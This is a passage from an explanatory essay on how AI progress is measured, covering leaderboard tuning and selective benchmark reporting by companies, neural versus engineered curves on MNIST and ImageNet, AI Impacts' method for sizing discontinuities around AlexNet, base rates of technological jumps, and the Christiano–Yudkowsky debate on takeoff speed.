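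Companies can also tune models to the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. The model's win rate on a test designed to resemble the site rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. The extra data brought only limited benefits on other tasks. A curve for such a benchmark can rise steeply while the models' general abilities barely change.

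Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Reporting scores this way raises the curve on every benchmark, although no single model performs that well on all of them.

It is less clear how common such practices are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares nine benchmarks on which leading companies had reported scores with ten on which they had not. If companies were gaming the first group, their models should look more capable on it than on the second. There was no statistically significant evidence of this. But 19 benchmarks is a small sample, and the method estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so if every company gamed a benchmark to the same extent, the benchmark would look easier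 rather than the models more capable.

Companies can make their models look better without improving any score by choosing which benchmarks to mention. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 companies and other developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release, which is too little data to draw a curve. With this much choice, a developer can highlight the tests on which its new model improved most, and a collection of such announcements will make progress look more sudden than it was.

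## Separate curves for neural and engineered methods

A running-best curve contains only the leading method's scores. If neural networks spent years catching up with engineered methods, the curve would show none of that progress. Drawing a separate curve for each kind of method can show it, provided somebody tested the networks while they were still behind.

### A method that improves below the record

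Suppose that engineered methods start with an error rate of 30% and improve by one point a year, while neural networks start at 50% and improve by five. After t years,

engineered error = 30 − t

neural error = 50 − 5t.

The two lines meet in year 5, at 25%. The record then depends on when people first enter a neural network.

| Year | Engineered | Neural | Record if networks always compete | Record if networks first compete in year 7 |
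|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 26% | 30% | 26% | 26% |
| 5 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 24% | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| 7 | 23% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 8 | 22% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If networks always compete, the record starts falling five times as fast in year 5, but it never jumps. If they first compete in year 7, the record drops from 24% to 15% in a single year. Engineered methods would not have reached 15% until year 15, so the record is suddenly eight years ahead of its trend, even though the networks improved at the same pace in both cases.

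More generally, let engineered methods improve by a points a year and neural ones by b, and let the networks enter d years after the lines cross. The record then jumps ahead by

(b/a − 1) × d years.

With the numbers above, this is (5 − 1) × 2 = 8 years. A delay of two and a half years would produce a ten-year jump. If engineered methods have almost stopped improving, a is tiny and even a short delay produces a very large jump.

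Late entry produces a jump followed by a steeper slope, which is roughly the pattern in the ImageNet record after 2012. But a real breakthrough that led to further gains would look the same. Only scores from networks that still scored below engineered methods can distinguish the two explanations. Trackers are least likely to have those scores because their compilers mostly want results near the record.

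### MNIST split by method

MNIST is the best early benchmark for drawing separate curves because researchers tested both kinds of method on it for years. In Eckersley and Nasser's table, the best engineered error fell from 0.56% in 2002 to 0.52% in 2013, and the best neural error fell from 0.40% in 2003 to 0.21% in 2013. Of the 10,000 test digits, engineered methods got four more right after eleven years and neural networks got nineteen more right after ten. The standard error for the engineered scores is about seven digits, so engineered methods may not have improved.

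The 2013 date is also too late. Eckersley and Nasser list a 2007 paper on deformation models at 0.54%, as does Benenson's *Classification datasets results*. The paper's method gives each digit the label of the training digits it most resembles, allowing parts of the image to shift slightly when comparing them. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists a second version of the method at 0.52%. The 2013 system only matched that, so the engineered curve is flat for its last six years.

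A more serious gap is that the table begins in 2002, with two engineered systems. Neural networks had already led in 1995, but the table makes them appear to have arrived in 2003 and immediately taken over. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, compared the methods available at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1995. Boosted LeNet 4, a combination of three neural networks, had the lowest error, 0.7%, while the best engineered methods had about 1.1%. LeCun had a stake in the success of the networks, but his co-authors included Vladimir Vapnik, who helped invent their main rival, the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM finds the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest margin on either side.

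With the older results restored, the two curves look like this:

| Year | Best engineered error | Best neural error |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 1998 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 2002 | 0.56% | 0.7% |
| 2003 | 0.56% | 0.40% |
| 2007 | 0.52% | 0.39% |
| 2010 | 0.52% | 0.35% |
| 2012 | 0.52% | 0.23% |
| 2013 | 0.52% | 0.21% |

Engineered methods halved their error between 1995 and 2002 while the neural record did not improve, and an SVM trained on shifted copies of the digits took the lead from neural networks. A year later a neural network reached 0.40% error, and engineered methods never caught up again. LeCun and colleagues call the entries on their page "a few examples", so the neural curve may be missing some small steps between 1998 and 2003, but the steeper curve in 2002 was still a bad guide to which method would win.

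MNIST contains a good example of steady improvement below the record, but both methods in it, convolutional and plain networks, are neural. A convolutional network such as LeNet applies the same small feature detector to every part of the picture, while each unit in a plain network's first layer has a separate weight for every pixel.

| | 1995 | 2003 | 2006 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best convolutional network | 0.7% | 0.40% | 0.39% | 0.39% |
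| Best plain network | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.35% |

Plain networks cut their error by more than three quarters in fifteen years, but the running-best curve shows only the final result. They took the record in 2010 by misclassifying four fewer digits than the previous best method. This matches the model's prediction that a method people keep testing while it is behind will pass the leader without a jump.

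### Hybrids and doubtful labels

Splitting the results requires labeling each system, but some systems are both neural and engineered. In 2007 Lauer and colleagues used a neural network to learn features and an SVM to classify them, with an error of 0.54%. A 2008 system that also used learned features and an SVM had an error of 0.59%. A 2003 system did the reverse, feeding the output of hand-designed filters into a neural network, and had an error of 0.68%. Such hybrids go back at least to the 1995 comparison, in which LeCun and colleagues matched each digit to the training digits with the most similar LeNet 4 features. The error was 1.1%, no better than that of LeNet 4 alone.

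On MNIST, labeling the hybrids as neural or engineered doesn't change either curve, because no hybrid beat the best neural network or the best engineered method of its time.

The SVM is harder to classify. When it works directly on pixels, it has no hand-designed features, and people mainly choose the formula for comparing two images. If "engineered" covers only systems with a hand-designed way of describing or matching shapes, the best engineered error rate in 2002 rises from 0.56% to 0.63%. Engineered methods still lead that year, but by only seven misclassified digits.

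Excluding systems trained on artificially distorted digits makes a much larger difference, because the best neural scores came from networks trained that way. Among the remaining systems that LeCun and colleagues list, the best neural error rate was 0.95% in 1998, 0.60% in 2006 and 0.53% in 2009. The best engineered methods had error rates of 0.63% in 2002 and 0.52% in 2007. The networks misclassified 32 more test digits than the engineered methods in 2002 and one more in 2009, so they were catching up for most of the decade.

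It's debatable whether this comparison is fairer. The 2007 engineered method needed no distorted copies because its designers had built in a way of comparing pictures that allows for small distortions, so a slightly bent seven still counts as a seven. The rule penalises networks for learning this from the training set.

### Neural entries at ImageNet before 2012

ImageNet is a much worse benchmark for testing whether neural networks caught up gradually, because its neural curve effectively starts with AlexNet. Berg, Li and Deng (2010), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010*, report that the first contest drew 35 submissions from 11 teams. They rank five of the learning methods that teams used, none of which is a neural network.

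The full list of 2010 entries on ImageNet's results page includes one that used a neural network. A team from the Harbin Institute of Technology used the network to shorten a list of hand-designed features, then passed the shortened list to a simple classifier. The entry's error was 98.83%, compared with 99.5% for five random guesses among 1,000 categories and 80% for the organisers' own simple baseline. The network never worked on the pixels, so its failure is little evidence of how a convolutional network would have done.

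A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which finished fifth with 54.4% against the winner's 28.2%, came closer in spirit. One of its members, Jim Mutch, had worked on a vision system modelled on the brain, which he and Lowe describe in *Object class recognition and localization using sparse features with limited receptive fields*. The system alternates between matching small templates and keeping the strongest match, somewhat like a convolutional network, but begins with hand-designed filters. The team didn't say in its brief notes on its entries whether it used this system.

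The winning methods in 2011 were also engineered. ImageNet (2011) credits the classification prize to a team that used Fisher vectors and the prize for locating objects to a team that used a hand-designed method of proposing regions to examine. So it seems that no network that learned from pixels entered before 2012.

People were entering such networks in other contests, and in January 2011 convolutional networks led the online round of the traffic-sign contest. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark's *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)* (2011) lists an entry from Cireşan's laboratory first, with 98.98% correct, and another team's convolutional network with 98.97%. The top entry's name, "cnn_hog3", suggests that it combined a convolutional network with HOG, a hand-designed summary of edges. Researchers also tried networks on ImageNet's pictures outside the contest. But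 the 2012 network by Le and colleagues, described in LibreTexts' *Recent progress in image recognition*, sorted images into twenty times as many categories as the contest did, so its score can't fill the gap in the contest's curve.

The winning neural error fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 6.7% in 2014, or nearly five points a year. Extending that line backwards gives a rough guess for the missing neural scores of about 21% in 2011 and 26% in 2010. The engineered winners had errors of 25.8% in 2011 and 28.2% in 2010. If the guess is right, a neural network would have won both contests, and the 2012 jump would be entirely due to neural networks entering late.

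This guess assumes that networks improved steadily through 2012, which is the point in dispute. LeCun attributed AlexNet's success partly to eight months of trying tricks, and without them a 2011 entry might have scored far worse than 21%. CIFAR-10 offers some support for the gradual view, since a neural network was only 3.5 points behind the record there in mid-2010, but how that network would have scored on large photographs is unknown.

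### Aircraft and the Atlantic record

Katja Grace, who wrote the 2013 survey, found a clear case of late entry while studying technological trends for AI Impacts. Until 1919, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic, and the fastest liners had been getting gradually quicker for about eighty years. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the liners' average speed. Their flight advanced the record by more than a century of progress at the old rate.

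Planes had been getting faster for sixteen years before they affected the crossing record, because they couldn't fly far enough. The Wright brothers' first plane could do about 30 miles an hour in 1903, a speed that the record-holding liners averaged around 1909. If it had been able to fly about 1,600 miles, it would have put the record only about six years ahead, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. When planes finally had enough range, all the gains in speed affected the record at once.

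Someone watching the right curve could have predicted such a jump. Grace makes this point about the first intercontinental missile, in 1957, which could carry a weapon from Moscow to New York in 24 minutes instead of about 14 hours. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to be extremely fast to cross an ocean. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and anyone who plotted rocket speeds could have worked out that the record delivery time would drop sharply as soon as rockets had the range.

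For ImageNet, computing power would be the counterpart of range. AlexNet trained for a week on graphics cards, and the same training would probably have taken months on ordinary processors.

The parallel is loose, though, because a plane with too little range sets no time, whereas a network too small for the task would still have got a score. Harbin's 98.83% suggests that the prospect of a bad score did not deter everyone. Computing power was also no longer a barrier by the time the 2011 contest closed on 20 October, as Krizhevsky had released *cuda-convnet* almost four months earlier. Part of the delay may have been because few people who worked on networks thought of entering, or expected to do well.

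### Whether weak early versions make a takeover gradual

The same issue divides people who argue about AI "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to transforming the world. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects it to be gradual. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already change the world enormously.

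Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's prediction in economic terms. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano thinks it will double over a four-year period before it ever doubles in a single year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, expects a much more abrupt change. He and Christiano went through the essay together in 2021. Both accept that weaker systems will come first, but they disagree about how much those systems will matter. According to Christiano, people who expect a fast takeoff think something will make weak AI radically less useful than strong AI, much as a short range made early planes useless for crossing oceans.

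The best argument on Yudkowsky's side is that a precursor can exist for years and do almost nothing. Commenters on the debate gave the example of crude cars, which existed long before good ones but attracted little money while horses were better, and didn't displace horses until they had improved a great deal. The steady improvement of cars, clear in hindsight, would not have helped someone who bred carriage horses. A neglected method also has more room to improve once people and money move to it. Something like this happened at ImageNet, where the great majority of entries in 2013 used convolutional networks and more teams took part than in the previous three years combined.

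Christiano accepts that new methods which improve faster keep overtaking old ones, but says they usually start out worse, catch up and then pull ahead, so the curve bends rather than jumps. He thinks it is rare for a technology to be far better than its predecessors as soon as it is possible at all, for example because nobody can build a small, cheap version. For algorithms, he roughly guesses that about 10% of progress, on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps on problems people care about.

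Christiano pressed the point again, using games as his example, when he, Cotra and Yudkowsky talked a few days later. He thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump made by AlphaGo, the neural Go program that beat a world champion in 2016. He asked whether Yudkowsky expected neural networks to cause a noticeable jump in a graph of chess programs' strength. AI Impacts' chess series shows no large jump up to 2018, which favours Christiano's view, but it stops before most of the strongest programs had adopted neural networks, so it doesn't really answer his question.

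The two-curve model helps locate the disagreement. Both of its records come from the same steadily improving method, and a slightly worse network always exists a year earlier. Christiano's premise is therefore true in both cases, yet one record still has an eight-year jump. To rule out such jumps, he must also assume that the delay d is short, meaning that people start using a new method about as soon as it becomes competitive.

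On MNIST the delay was close to zero, and the lead changed by small margins. On ImageNet the delay may have been a year or two, but a research group that stayed away lost at most some prestige. A company with an AI system that could outperform everyone else's would lose far more by waiting, so there is good reason to expect shorter delays in future.

Even a short delay can cause a large jump in the record if the new method improves fast enough. If it improves fifty times as fast as the old one, entering three months late puts the record about twelve years ahead of the old method's trend.

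## Measuring a jump against the past trend

To measure how many years a record is ahead of trend, researchers have to reconstruct the past trend, usually long afterwards, and choose its shape, starting point and units of progress. AI Impacts set out its rules for these choices in December 2019. By those rules, AlexNet's 2012 result on ImageNet was three to six years ahead of trend, short of the ten years the group counts as a substantial discontinuity. If the 2011 winner had done slightly worse, the same result could have been more than ten years ahead.

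### The calculation

For each new result in a series, AI Impacts first decides what the trend looked like before it. It assumes the trend was linear (rising by the same amount every year) or exponential (rising by the same percentage every year) unless the data clearly follow another shape. It usually treats curves that do not bend upwards as linear and tends to treat ambiguous ones as exponential. It also chooses where the trend starts. If a series was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, AI Impacts may compare a result from 1992 only with the trend since 1967.

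The past rate is the average between two points, not a line of best fit:

rate = (last result − earlier result) / years between them

jump = (new result − last result) / rate − years since the last result

In AI Impacts' example, a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. It now stands at 800. At the past rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

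For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the results. Suppose the measure in the example had risen from 580 to 600 over ten years. That is 2 units a year on a linear trend, or about 0.34% a year on an exponential one. At the exponential rate, going from 600 to 800 takes 85 years, so the jump is 80 years instead of 95.

A jump of at least ten years is "substantial" and one of at least a hundred is "large". The researcher then calls the discontinuity "robust" if they judge that the new result clearly departs from an established trend. A jump of several centuries can fail this test if the earlier data are sparse or erratic. Robustness has no numerical rule, so two careful researchers could disagree about it.

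After a single jump, AI Impacts keeps the old trend as its best guess. It generally starts a new, faster trend only after two jumps in a row. A lasting change of slope can therefore appear in the results as two discontinuities.

### AlexNet's three to six years

The winning error rates at ImageNet were 28.19% in 2010, 25.77% in 2011 and 16.42% for AlexNet in 2012. The error fell by 2.42 points in the first year and by 9.35 points in the second. At the earlier rate, a 9.35-point reduction would have taken 3.9 years. AlexNet achieved it in one, so the jump put it 2.9 years ahead of the past trend.

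AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* repeats the calculation on two other scales. One is the logarithm of the error rate, which measures progress by how many times the error has halved. The other is the reciprocal of the error rate, which is the average number of pictures per mistake and rose from 3.55 in 2010 to 3.88 in 2011 and 6.09 in 2012.

| Scale | Gain, 2010–2011 | Gain, 2011–2012 | Years of past progress | Jump in years |
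|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 2.42 points | 9.35 points | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm | 0.13 halvings | 0.65 halvings | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Reciprocal | 0.33 pictures per mistake | 2.21 pictures per mistake | 6.6 | 5.6 |

The three answers come in this order whenever an error rate keeps falling. The logarithm gives a larger jump than the raw error, and the reciprocal gives a larger one still, because both give more weight to improvements made when errors are already low.

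On the 2010 pictures, AlexNet cut the record error from 25.7% to 17.0%. Assuming the results were a year apart, that jump equals 2.5, 3.5 or 4.8 years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on the scale. The comparison is fairer because all the results are on the same pictures, but there are still only two earlier results.

### If the 2011 winner had done worse

Only two contests came before AlexNet, so the past trend is the difference between their winning scores. The next table shows how the size of AlexNet's jump depends on the second score.

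| Winning error in 2011 | Jump on raw error | Jump on logarithm | Jump on reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.0% | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 25.77% (actual) | 2.9 years | 4.0 years | 5.6 years |
| 26.5% | 5.0 years | 6.7 years | 9.2 years |
| 27.0% | 7.9 years | 10.5 years | 14.3 years |
| 27.5% | 15 years | 20 years | 27 years |

If the 2011 error had been 27.0%, AlexNet would have been a substantial discontinuity on two of the three scales. On the reciprocal scale, 26.6% would have been enough, which is less than a percentage point above the actual 2011 error. A higher 2011 error increases the jump because it makes the earlier progress slower and AlexNet's improvement larger.

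An error of 27% would not have been surprising. A team from Xerox's European research centre won in 2011, and its 2012 entry, on a slightly different set of categories, had an error of 27.1%. The runner-up in 2011 had 31.0%, which was worse than the 2010 winner. If the Xerox team had not entered in 2011, the record would not have moved that year. The past rate would have been zero, and the formula would have put any improvement in 2012 infinitely far ahead of the trend.

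Chance in the selection of test pictures is a much smaller problem. On 100,000 pictures, a score near 26% has a standard error of about 0.14 points, so chance alone would be very unlikely to turn 25.77% into 27%. The main uncertainty is which teams entered and how good their systems were that year, which the scores' margins of error do not include.

### Which scale to use

AI Impacts prefers the logarithm or the reciprocal to the raw error, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. That preference is surely right over a long history, since a raw error rate cannot keep falling at a constant pace near zero. It is less clearly right for the years around AlexNet. The winning error fell almost linearly on the raw scale, by 4.7 points in 2013 and 5.1 points in 2014, before the drop slowed to about three points in 2015.

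Grace points out that progress slowing on one measure is always speeding up on another, so no scale is neutral. If a chess program keeps doubling in speed, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its Elo rating rises in a straight line. In translation, accuracy gains had been getting smaller, but Grace argues that one more percentage point probably makes a program much more useful at 90% accuracy than at 30%. She warns against simply using the most intuitive measure, which may be unrelated to what people care about.

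The best scale for measuring error depends on the use. Raw error suits a company that pays staff to correct wrong labels, and AlexNet would have saved it about nine corrections per hundred pictures. The reciprocal of the error suits someone who needs long runs without a mistake. For the pace of research, the logarithm seems the best default. It gives a straight line if each year's work removes the same share of the remaining errors, and it fits AI Impacts' preference for exponential trends in ambiguous cases. On that scale, AlexNet was four years ahead of the past trend.

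A similar choice arises between measures of different quantities. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the past trend in energy per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, though its evidence on cost was weak. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was about 2,000 years ahead in the speed of sending a short message. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

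### Which past trend to use

The land speed record never jumped more than ten years ahead of a single straight trend, but AI Impacts finds jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years when it divides the record's history into several straight trends.

The shape of the trend can matter even more. Measured against linear or exponential trends, the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 show eleven substantial discontinuities in tonnage and six in weight. They show none against a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and would reach infinity at a definite date. With a hyperbolic trend, the *Great Eastern* is 11 or 13 years ahead of the trend instead of about 400. But this hyperbola reaches infinity in the late 1860s, so it fits the past but predicts impossible sizes soon afterwards. Removing every jump from a history therefore doesn't necessarily make a curve a better description of it.

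The early image benchmarks are just as sensitive to the period used to set the trend. On MNIST, the lowest number of misclassified test digits fell by four between 2006 and 2010, after falling by only one between 2003 and 2006. The 2010 result is eight years ahead of trend at the 2003–2006 pace, but more than two years behind at the average pace since 1995.

The choice of starting point changes the measured size of the February 2012 jump on CIFAR-10 but not the conclusion. The next table uses the restored series under the open rule, which allows any program.

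| Start of the past trend | Jump on raw error | Jump on logarithm | Jump on reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | 1.2 years | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| August 2010 | 2.8 years | 3.8 years | 5.3 years |

The figures from August 2010 are close to AlexNet's. By this measure, neural networks moved the record on a small benchmark about as far ahead of its trend as they moved ImageNet's eight months later. The small benchmark's series contains more earlier results, so its case is somewhat better supported, but the series still covers less than two years.

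Forecasters of AI progress face the same choice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted an exponential curve to a measure of their capability. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a combination of S-shaped curves to the few available results, and predicts that progress will level off soon unless there is another breakthrough as large as the models' ability to reason. A future model that matched METR's forecast would be far above the trend predicted by the S-shaped curves.

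Critics think this freedom makes the search for continuity almost worthless. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten argues that, after the fact, people can always find some measure, group or period for which a straight line roughly fits. A commenter in *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, discussing nuclear weapons, objects to picking the time window and the measure "in order to fit a narrative".

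AI Impacts partly guards against this by judging each result only against the trend up to that date, so a jump doesn't become part of the trend used to judge it. But the researchers who chose the trend's shape and starting year already knew the later results, unlike a forecaster at the time. A stricter method would be to make those choices before looking at the later results.

Forecasts made that way can do reasonably well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale of ability, reports that a trend drawn in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated later progress.

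### How often technologies jump

AlexNet was one of the cases AI Impacts investigated. The number of trends is 37 in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* and 38 on the project's main page. AI Impacts found the following in the 38 trends.

| | All jumps of at least ten years | Robust jumps of at least a century |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 14 |
| Share of trends with at least one | 53% | 32% |

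Ten events produced the fourteen large, robust jumps, since one event can affect several trends. The 1919 flight across the Atlantic, for example, set records for both passengers and military payloads. Another event was the 1987 discovery of a superconductor, which put the record for the highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance 140 years ahead of the earlier trend. Most of the 88 jumps were not robust, often because the earlier trend was too unclear.

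Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those, a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. This was a quick observation rather than a careful test, but ImageNet's record error rate also kept falling faster after 2012 than before.

AI Impacts was looking for jumps, so these trends are not a representative sample of technology. It collected about ninety suggestions from Facebook, Quora, personal contacts and a public offer of rewards, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. The group therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are in similar trends. Some of the trends cover short periods and may have had jumps outside them, which creates a smaller bias in the other direction.

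The number of discontinuities also depended heavily on what was measured. Trends in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while trends closer to what a product was for, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, averaged 0.3, none of them large. A benchmark error rate is arguably closer to the second kind, but AI Impacts had only six such trends, so this is weak evidence about AI.

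### Sempere's fifty technologies

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list compiled without regard to jumps. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology and judged whether each had a discontinuity, mostly by reading its Wikipedia article. He thought 19 had one, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24% of the list.

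Sempere then guessed that a more thorough investigation would confirm about a third of the big cases as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense. That leaves four out of 50, which he rounded up to about 10%. Among the big cases after printing, the discontinuity came after 88 years on average, counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. This gives roughly a 1% chance per year for a technology that will have a discontinuity at some point, or 0.1% per year for a technology chosen at random.

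Sempere's guess of a third has some support. A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the group had investigated eight items on his list. Sempere had rated seven of these as plausibly big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had found large, robust discontinuities in three of those seven. That is 43%, a little higher than his guess, but with so few cases the true share could easily be half or twice that.

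Sempere's list is a fairer sample than AI Impacts' collection, but he had no data series for most of the technologies and relied on his own impressions. He suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. He also thought that AI Impacts' requirement of a clear earlier trend excluded real jumps that lacked good data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press. If so, the right figure would lie between his 8% and 24%.

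### From past technologies to AI

AI Impacts and Sempere both estimate about 0.1% per year for large, robust discontinuities. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI Impacts averaged over trends of very different lengths and Sempere's figure depends on his guess of a third.

The estimated chance of a large jump depends more on whether the rate is per year or per record than on the rate's exact value. AI Impacts also reports that 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities, and that such jumps made up 14% of all progress. Suppose an AI benchmark has 30 new records in three years. At 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one large, robust jump is about 0.3%. At 1.4% per record, treating the records as independent, it is about one in three. The two estimates differ about a hundredfold because progress on AI benchmarks is much faster than in most of the historical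 trends.

It is also unclear how broad a category AI is. The AI Impacts team member pointed out that a broad field contains many technologies, so a jump somewhere in it is more likely than a jump in any one of them. Sempere checked this against his list and found big discontinuities in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones, though medium-sized discontinuities were more common in the broad ones. He raised his estimate of the chance of a large, robust discontinuity in AI to about 30%, and put the yearly chance at 2% if there is to be one. He admitted that he had not derived these numbers in a principled way.

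AI Impacts calls the base rate for all technologies "extremely low". This is hard to reconcile with large, robust jumps in 32% of its trends, even allowing for how the trends were selected. AI Impacts dates the page with this claim to February 2018 and updated it in May 2020, a month after publishing the full results, but the page still mentions only around five verified discontinuities of more than ten years. The claim is easier to defend if it refers to the chance of a jump in a particular trend in a particular year.

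A more basic objection is that years of progress may be the wrong unit for a fast-moving field. In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, one commenter imagined a secret American AI project that had spent a trillion dollars when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Spending on AI computation was then growing so fast that this ten-thousandfold increase would have been slightly less than four years ahead of trend. It would probably have shocked everyone in the field, but it would not count as a substantial discontinuity under AI Impacts' rules.

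A measure can also improve smoothly while what AI can do changes suddenly. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. The step from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, and the step from 66 to 200 transforms society, but the logarithm of the IQ rises in a straight line. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, made the same complaint about perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. The GPT models roughly followed the existing trend in perplexity, but nobody could have used it to predict when the models would become useful.

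Christiano replied that critics who find perplexity uninteresting should name a measure they do care about, such as the money people pay for AI's work, and he would predict gradual progress in that too. This is a fair challenge, because a claim about sudden change is hard to test until someone says what will change. But it also means that smooth benchmark records alone do not support his view, and someone has to show that the measures people care about are smooth as well.

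Astral Codex Ten calls another problem "reference class tennis". One side compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, the other compares it to the atomic bomb, and both have enough analogies to continue indefinitely. AI Impacts and Sempere improve on this by counting many cases instead of choosing one, but they still have to assume that the next advance in AI resembles a typical technology on their lists.

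### What two earlier results can support

AI Impacts requires at least two earlier results to measure a jump, and AlexNet had exactly two. Two results are enough to calculate a rate of progress, but not how much the record normally varies around it, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". The jump would therefore have been hard to call robust even if AlexNet had been fifty years ahead of the trend.

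On the raw scale, AlexNet could not have reached the ten-year threshold. At 2.42 points a year, going from 25.77% to zero takes 10.6 years, and one year had already passed, so even a system with no errors would have been only 9.6 years ahead. A substantial discontinuity was possible on the other two scales, but AlexNet would have needed an error of 9.6% on the logarithmic scale or 13.3% on the reciprocal scale. Only those two calculations can therefore test whether AlexNet was a ten-year jump.

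A formal statistical test cannot rescue the case either. The usual one, the Chow test, asks whether two straight lines, one before a given date and one after it, fit much better than a single line:

F = [(E₁ − E₂) / 2] / [E₂ / (n − 4)]

Here E₁ is the total squared error of the single line, E₂ is the total squared error of the two lines, and n is the number of results. A large F is evidence of a break. Each line has a slope and a starting level, so fitting two lines means estimating four numbers, and the test needs at least five results. ImageNet had three results by the end of 2012, too few for the test.

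*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI models' judgement about research experiments with that of human experts, and has enough results to use this test. It tries every possible break date and keeps the largest F, then uses resampled data to check how often chance would produce one that large. The trend in one score, the compute multiplier, plotted against the models' general capability, changed at GPT-5.2 (p = 0.003). The same search found no significant break in a second score, the performance multiplier (p = 0.12). A formal test removes some of the judgement from AI Impacts' method, but the result still depends on which score is tested.

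AlexNet's result therefore rules out little more than a very large jump relative to a single year's progress. It fits the field's sense in 2012 that something abrupt had happened, since four to nearly seven years of progress arrived in one. Someone who extended the line from 2010 and 2011 would have expected an error of about 23.4% in 2012, and AlexNet's 16.4% only around the 2015 contest, when the winning error was actually 3.57%.

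## Sorting thousands of curves by shape

AlexNet's jump is hard to judge because its benchmark had only two earlier results. Ott and colleagues instead collected 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers with Code and used a program to group the longer curves by shape. They concluded that progress on benchmarks is "rather unpredictable" and prone to sudden bursts. However, their method ignores the size of each gain and how long it took, and it would probably class the restored CIFAR-10 curve as steady growth despite its clear jump in 2012.

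### Three groups of curves

Ott and colleagues start from three patterns, each with an example. On ImageNet, the record rises steadily. On UCF101, a collection of short videos of human actions, it rises early and then stops. On a benchmark called PROTEINS, it barely moves for a long time and then rises sharply.

Most benchmarks had too few results to sort. Ott and colleagues kept only record curves with at least five entries over at least a year, which left 654 benchmarks, about one in six. This rule excludes some of the most abrupt histories. For example, if one system raises the best score on a benchmark from 50% to 95% and nobody improves on it, the curve has only two entries.

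The 654 benchmarks produced 1,079 curves because many have several scoring rules, each with its own curve. A system that does well under one rule usually does well under the others, so the curves represent far fewer than 1,079 independent histories.

To compare the curves, Ott and colleagues first flipped the error rates so that higher always meant better, and kept each record's value until the next record. They then rescaled each curve vertically to run from 0 to 1, and horizontally to a common length.

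A self-organising map sorted the results, beginning with a few template curves of random shape. The program picks a real curve, finds the closest template and moves that template slightly towards the curve. Neighbouring templates can move too, but they hardly do with the settings used here. After 50,000 of these adjustments, each template resembles an average of the curves nearest to it. The program then assigns each real curve to the group of its closest template.

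| Group | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early saturation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% |

The user of a self-organising map chooses how many templates it has, and the map assigns every curve to one of them. Getting three groups is therefore not evidence that benchmark histories naturally fall into three types. Ott and colleagues write that gains on particular tasks usually follow no clearly identifiable pattern, so many curves may match their assigned template only loosely.

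### What the stretching removes

Here are two invented benchmarks. On Benchmark A, a new record comes every three months. On Benchmark B, one comes every two years.

| Record | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Either curve after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40% | 0 |
| 2 | 90.1% | 44% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 90.2% | 48% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 90.3% | 52% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 91.0% | 80% | 1 |

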